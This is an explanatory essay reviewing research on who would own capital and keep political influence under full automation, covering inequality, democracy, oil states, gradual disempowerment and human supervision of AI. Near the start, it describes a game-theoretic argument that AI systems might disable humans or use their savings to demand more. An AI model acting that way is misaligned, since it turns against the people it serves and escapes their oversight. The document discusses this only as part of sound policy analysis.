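Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to be able to hold property and make contracts, as corporations can. They use game theory to argue that under current law, humans and AI systems would each do best by disabling the other, even though both would lose from the fight. An AI system that owned property would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that if AI systems turned out to be loyal, granting these rights would cost people little, because the systems could give their money back.

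This is nearly the opposite of Millidge's advice, since letting AI systems earn and save would start to shrink the human share. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects that AI systems with property rights would eventually own all the capital, even if everyone respected humans' property.

The earlier table suggests that humans' share of the economy would depend on how much of the gains AI systems are allowed to keep. If they kept 10%, humans would still own 63% of a world economy that had grown 100-fold. That might be a good trade for humans if it prevented a war, but it would be a bad one if AI systems would have obeyed the law anyway, or if they used their savings to demand a larger share.

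### Most people own very little

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assume that humans will still own capital and ask which people will own it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more concentrated over time, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty's theory of inequality was wrong about the past but would hold under full automation. Machines have needed workers to operate them, so as the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. For example, if the owners of capital double their holdings and the yearly return falls from 10% to 4%, their total income drops by a fifth. If machines no longer needed workers, the return might fall only to 8%, and the owners' income would rise by 60%.

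Some people would enter that future with a huge advantage. The table shows how publicly traded shares were divided among American households in 2023, according to Trammell and Patel. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Households, by wealth | Share of all stock | Average holding compared with that of all households |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times as large |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times as large |
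| Next 40% | 6% | 15% as large |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2% as large |

If all income came from shares, an average household in the top group would receive 2,700 times as much as one in the bottom half. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is housing, and automation would not raise its value much. Solar panels and robot factories might one day need more land, but most of the value of a median American house is in the building or the neighbourhood, since, as Trammell and Patel note, its price would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

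The gap could then keep widening. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests 50%. Their wealth grows by 18% and 10% a year, and after fifty years the first family is about 33 times as rich. In the past, a rich family's heirs might spend its fortune, and a poor person with a good idea could build a new one. Trusts already limit how quickly heirs can spend, as entails once protected landed estates, and AI could come up with the good ideas instead of the poor person.

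Poor countries could suffer in the same way. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich countries by bringing in machines that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop if machines did not need workers. Owning natural resources would help some countries only a little, because resources earn a small share of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poorer countries.

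### Would inequality really grow without limit?

The economist Brian Albrecht objects that capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that workers' share would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly, or if investors found it worthwhile to keep adding capital forever. The second condition is hard to meet because rapid progress soon makes old machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose around 30% of their value each year, so an investor who wants a 4% return must earn about 34% a year from the chips before subtracting that loss. If returns eventually fell below that level, investment would stop growing, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

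Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, because robot factories could easily move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. If it earns 100%, this takes about seven months. Albrecht replies that as long as workers still matter to production, a tax that discourages investment also lowers their wages. Both arguments could be right at different times, so it would be important not to introduce the tax too early.

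L Rudolf L expects little redistribution, relying on *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. Piketty instead credits political movements against aristocratic and colonial societies, according to Conversations with Tyler, a podcast that interviewed him. Sweden seems to support Piketty, since its richest families lost much of their share of wealth even though the country stayed out of both world wars. But Swedish workers had unions and the vote by then, so Sweden is weak evidence about what would happen to people whose work nobody needs.

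L Rudolf L's best case is a richer, more unequal and unchanging version of Norway, where everyone lives well on wealth from machines instead of oil but nobody can rise by talent or effort. Alexander thinks this underrates the ways a fortune can shrink. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth might be less generous to immortal ones who did nothing. Fortunes could also be divided among many children, though he doubts this would change much, because some of the rich would keep theirs whole, as British landowners did by leaving their estates to the eldest son.

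Alexander also thinks that people without capital would need very little help. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* points out that if the economy grows 100-fold, 1% of it will equal today's entire economy. Anyone with $25,000 in shares would have $2.5 million. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson goes further and asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met every material need. He also expects people to keep paying for human company and human art.

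The arithmetic is right, but people without capital would still be dependants, even if they were well-off. Somebody would have to decide to give them the 1%, and they would have no property to fall back on if that person changed his mind. Many people could be in this position, since 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Growth of 100-fold would also take time, and a worker who lost her job at the beginning might have to wait years before the economy was rich enough for a gift of 1% to be generous.

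Giving everyone an equal share at the outset might not be enough either, if people can sell it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) criticises a scenario in which the wealthy end up controlling most of space because people can sell their claims to it. It argues that governments could simply make such claims impossible to sell. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a tradable voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold theirs cheaply. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, although rigged sales of the most valuable companies also helped them.

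## Would people keep political influence if their labour were not needed?

People could probably keep the vote for some time after employers and armies stopped needing them, but they would find it harder to defend. Workers can now strike and soldiers can refuse to fire, but full automation would make both threats ineffective. People without capital would then depend on the government for their income, so they would need political influence more than they do now. No country has automated most of its work, so researchers rely mainly on evidence from the history of democracy and from countries that depend on oil revenue.

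### Why Garfinkel expects democracy to recede

Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all were dictatorships until the past two hundred years. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it.

To explain what changed, he builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolt. Industry gave elites less to fear from voters. Peasants can divide an estate and keep farming it, but a car factory can't make cars once it is divided. The factory's owner can also threaten to build the next one abroad. And some of what voters want, such as schools, makes workers more productive. Industry also made it riskier to refuse reform, because crowds gather quickly in cities, mass armies train ordinary men to fight, and trouble in one part of a long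 supply chain spreads to the rest.

Full automation would remove both conditions. Schools would no longer raise profits, strikes would cost owners nothing, and machines might put down revolts. Voters might also demand more, because most of them would live on welfare while a few lived on investments they had done little to earn.

Garfinkel thought there was about an 80% chance that, if states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. The political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk had made a similar argument in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016). They expected elites either to take over the democratic process or to stop pretending that it existed.

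### What the long record can show

The age of the trend is enough to produce a figure close to Garfinkel's. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases where we know only how long something has lasted, and have no reason to think that we are seeing it near its beginning or its end:

chance of lasting at least T more years = age so far / (age so far + T)

A 200-year-old trend has a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years (200/1,200), but an 87% chance of lasting another 30 (200/230). So even if the record suggests that democracy is temporary, it gives little reason to expect democracy to end within the next few decades.

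The record is also hard to interpret without a theory. Nearly all the old dictatorships ruled farming societies. If farming kept democracy rare, we can learn little about an automated economy from five thousand years of history. Other long trends don't settle the question either, since European witch-hunting rose and vanished within about two centuries, while Christianity and Islam have spread for far longer without reversing. One reader noted that Garfinkel gave no figures for how often such trends reverse, and suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had looked into it.

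Weak states may have contributed more to democracy than industry did. The podcast Preposterous Universe describes David Stasavage's argument that democracy revived in Europe because European states were weak. European rulers knew less about their subjects than rulers in China or the Islamic world did, which made it harder to tax and control them. If Stasavage is right, AI surveillance could threaten democracy even without job losses.

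Recent figures look worse than they did when Garfinkel wrote. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) found that the proportion of democracies was at or near its peak on most measures. By the V-Dem Institute's measure, 52% of countries were democracies in 2020. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, or 49% democracies. The change is much larger when measured in people rather than countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, mostly because India is now classified as an autocracy. According to SweDev (2026), only about 7% of people live in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments also restrain the government.

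Mass automation cannot have caused this decline, because employers nearly everywhere still need workers. It also did not cause the collapse of many democracies between the world wars. Democracy can evidently recede while the economic conditions in Garfinkel's theory still hold. This suggests that democracy is more fragile than his theory implies, and less closely tied to the value of labour.

### Testing the theory

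*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and considers how widespread automation would affect each cause.

| What helped democracy | Likely effect of wide automation |
|---|---|
| Economic growth that narrowed income gaps | Faster growth, but probably wider gaps |
| Governments' need for mass armies | Weaker, as machines replace soldiers |
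| Employers' need for educated workers | Weaker, though AI companies still compete for a few experts |
| Democracies' lead in innovation | Smaller, if AI does the research |
| Democracies' success in war | Smaller, if motivated soldiers matter less |
| Democracies' better use of information | Smaller, if AI lets a central government process far more of it |

Nearly every row points in the same direction, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. One study in the review found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20%. Studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more. The last column contains von Knebel's judgements based on the literature, not measurements.

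Part of Garfinkel's theory is that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolt. Von Knebel doubts this part because countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a weak test, since the Swing rioters relied mainly on fire and hammers, and the English constituencies near their riots still turned towards reform. Von Knebel also mentions that armed drones might become cheap enough for rebels to threaten governments again, although they would then be cheap enough for terrorists too.

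Paul Tucker, a former central banker, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* that past inventions mostly helped people resist their rulers, with examples from the large shields of Greek infantrymen to firearms. Surveillance may be an exception. He cites research on China which found that surveillance reduces protest, and that protest leads the state to invest in more advanced technology.

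### Losing influence in several places at once

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend Garfinkel's argument about governments to the economy and culture. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on human work and participation. This does not require AI systems to rebel or plot. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand tasks to AI because it did them better or more cheaply, and those that refused would fall behind.

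People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also because institutions need them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, a growing part of the economy might build things for AI companies and AI systems instead. People could still become richer during this shift. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

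Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. People wrote about it online, companies trained later models on that writing, and some of those models imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

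Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law. Police officers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the families of its soldiers risks a coup. AI could replace the officers and soldiers, and could also write laws too complicated for anyone to follow without its help.

A loss in one area can weaken people in the others. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Fixing a problem in one area can also weaken people in another. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from ordinary people. If half of them refused to pay their taxes, it would lose 40% of its revenue. Now suppose that AI takes over most work, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income to prevent poverty. If ordinary people provide only 10% of revenue, the same protest would cost the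 government 5%, and it could end the protest by stopping the protesters' payments.

The same connections can also help people. Many governments eventually restricted smoking after scientists and campaigners changed public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues accept that influence can run in either direction. Their argument depends on people having too little leverage left to use these connections, and they do not estimate how likely that is or how long it would take.

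*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep diverting money and attention to visible crises. In the simulation, within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, people's ability to govern falls too far to recover. But Sahoo assumed the equations instead of estimating them from data, so these timescales are not evidence about any real government.

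### Countries that live on oil

The closest thing to a real test comes from rentier states, whose governments get much of their income from oil or minerals instead of from their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to put many governments in this position. A government funded by oil earns nothing extra by educating its people, and neither would one funded by taxes on AI companies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies), taxes on all companies provided 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine would treat a large rise in that share as a warning.

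Many studies have linked oil to less democracy, but the effects are often modest. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, reviews several of them. Michael Ross started much of this research with a 2001 study of 113 countries, which found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon found that, among 46 African countries between 1960 and 1995, the most resource-dependent scored 1.59 points lower on a democracy scale from −10 to +10 than the least dependent, a difference of 8% of the scale's range. Silje Aslaksen followed countries over time and found that a 10% rise in oil's share of the economy led to a long-run fall of about half a point on a seven-point scale of political rights. Even among American states, those with more oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

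Smith and Waldner think the apparent link between oil and autocracy comes largely from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might not exist as separate countries without oil. Similar places without oil may have become part of larger neighbours, so they don't appear in the comparison. After correcting for this, they found no evidence that oil prevents democracy. Venezuela paid for decades of democracy partly with oil money, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major producers.

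Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because some rulers feared revolt and bought support with public services. The rulers of an automated state might have no revolt to fear, and so less reason to provide those services.

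Norway is the most hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it saved the money in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not, which suggests that Norway's outcome was not just luck. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with Congo, and Simon Lermen objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. This is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but a weaker one of studies that compare countries before and after a discovery.

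A public fund like Norway's could matter even if automation raised wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrial economies, workers' share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that reduced that share could therefore raise pay. But if workers owned little of the capital, they might lose political influence even as their pay rose.

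Oil has never made people unnecessary, which limits the comparison with AI. Iran's Shah had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but strikes by oil workers cut them off, and his government fell the next year after the army stopped defending it. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army could have stayed in power without the workers or the soldiers.

### Institutions that outlast their causes

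Even if elites granted the vote because they needed people, they may not be able to take it back once they stop needing them. Treisman found that rich countries with a long history of democracy rarely become autocracies, and he estimated that the risk for the United States is extremely low. If AI makes such countries richer still, his results suggest that their democracies should be safe.

However, the V-Dem Institute no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. This shows that an old, rich democracy can deteriorate, but it does not refute Treisman, who was estimating the risk of outright autocracy. The wealth in his data also came mostly from economies that needed workers. He warned that his forecasts hold only if the forces that produced past patterns continue, and full automation would change one of the most important, the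 need for workers.

Borretti fears that AI will leave people powerless, but in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* he names inertia as the most likely reason he could be wrong. Retired people are a good counterexample to the idea that only workers have influence, because they have no labour to withdraw yet are among the most powerful voters in Western countries. However, the police, soldiers and officials in those countries are still people, and many of them have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

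An institution can also survive after losing much of its power. Hereditary peers kept seats in Britain's House of Lords for more than a century after it lost its veto. Voters could similarly go on electing governments that had less and less control over what AI systems did.

Since 1972, elected leaders have caused 76% of the cases in which a country lost its "free" rating from the American organisation Freedom House, while coups have caused 23%. A leader who wants to cancel an election needs officials to cancel it and police to clear the streets, and some of these people may refuse. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection, and the country's age and wealth might not make up for the loss.

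Habits of mind could still help people keep political influence. Tucker, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, argues that people come to value rules for their own sake and stop calculating whether each one benefits them. A leader who grew up in a democracy might never seriously consider ending it. This is less certain for leaders several generations later.

### Would the rich bother to take the vote away?

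Perhaps elites would leave people's rights alone because they cost so little. If automation made the rich hundreds of times richer, they could pay for everyone else's comfort and hardly notice. Their choice can be written roughly as

gain from ending democracy = what voters take − what the elite would give anyway − cost of repression

The figures below are invented, and show percentages of the elite's income.

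| Situation | Voters take | Elite would give anyway | Repression costs | Gain from ending democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial economy | 30 | 5 | 40 | −15 |
| Automated economy, same demands | 30 | 5 | 2 | 23 |
| Automated economy, modest demands | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

In the industrial economy, strikes and soldiers' pay make repression too expensive for the elite. Once machines make repression cheap, democracy is safe only if voters ask for little more than the elite would have given them anyway. Voters who keep their democracy may therefore be unable to use it to take much from the elite.

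Voters could also threaten things the rich care about more than money, such as control of the most powerful AI systems. Elites could respond without abolishing elections. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* argues that high inequality damages democracy partly by giving elites more influence over it. Von Knebel suggests another outcome, similar to the Gulf monarchies, in which rulers provide good services but allow people little say. He thinks such governments could be the most stable autocracies, because many people would support them.

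The argument that elites would tolerate democracy is more convincing if they are divided. Part of Britain's elite gained from the extension of the vote in the nineteenth century. If several rival groups controlled powerful AI, they might prefer elections to fighting one another, even if none of them needed the voters' labour. This arrangement would protect people only while no group could defeat the rest.

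### Supervising the machines

People may also remain necessary because someone has to control the AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base this argument on the history of factory work in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Before industrialisation, most jobs were manual labour. Machines took over much of it, and factory workers now spend a large part of their time programming machines, watching them and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

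They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and automatic cut-offs like household circuit breakers. They think businesses will pay for such controls because unreliable AI loses money, and that regulation should reinforce this. They do not expect a person to approve every decision, because the person would soon approve everything without looking and most of the benefit of automation would be wasted.

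The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* relies on people who use AI remaining about as capable as AI alone in most important tasks. It predicts, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did, human supervisors might add little except delay. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes the related objection that although people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscles, it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well.

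The economist Alex Imas, whom Borretti quotes, expects jobs monitoring AI to be temporary. He thinks the jobs that last will be those where customers want a human. Borretti replies that people in such jobs would have little power, because a strike by fitness instructors or personal chefs would not stop the economy. In France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, everyone benefits because a much smaller group, including lorry drivers and dockers, can bring the country to a halt.

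If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI supervisors could be such a group. Their influence would depend on whether they could stop the systems and whether they used that power to benefit others. Nineteenth-century coal miners and railway workers wanted the vote because they lacked it, so they shared an interest with other people who could not vote. A small number of well-paid supervisors might have no such interest in common with everyone else.

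Supervision could also make people better-informed voters. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models how people learn about public policy from their jobs. In the model, someone who coordinates different kinds of work understands more of how the economy fits together than someone who does one narrow task. Citizens would therefore understand more if AI took over specialised tasks, and less if it took over coordination. The supporting evidence is descriptive, so it does not show that the jobs cause the understanding.

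Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out military AI, which is the largest gap in their argument. Even if companies keep human supervisors because mistakes are expensive, a dictator might want an army without humans because soldiers can refuse to fire.

### What would tell these views apart?

These views lead to different expectations about things that people could observe before AI did all the work.

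| What happens | If influence depends on labour | If institutions last on their own | If people remain supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does much more of a country's work | Elections become less free, or matter less | Old democracies change little | People move into jobs controlling AI |
| A government automates its police and army | It gives way to protests less often | Courts and elections still restrain it | No prediction, because the argument leaves out military AI |
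| Some companies cut human supervision | They outgrow their rivals | No prediction | They have costly failures and lose customers |

Democracy is already declining for other reasons, so a general decline would not show that people lose political influence when their labour is not needed. To test this, researchers would need to compare countries that automated at different times and check whether democracy weakened more where governments and employers had stopped relying on people. They could also follow workers whose jobs changed because of automation, as *The Division of Understanding* suggests, to see whether their political judgement changed too.

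Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures could show a loss of influence that would not appear in election results. A more direct test would be to count how often voters get their way when most of them want one thing and the owners of AI want another.
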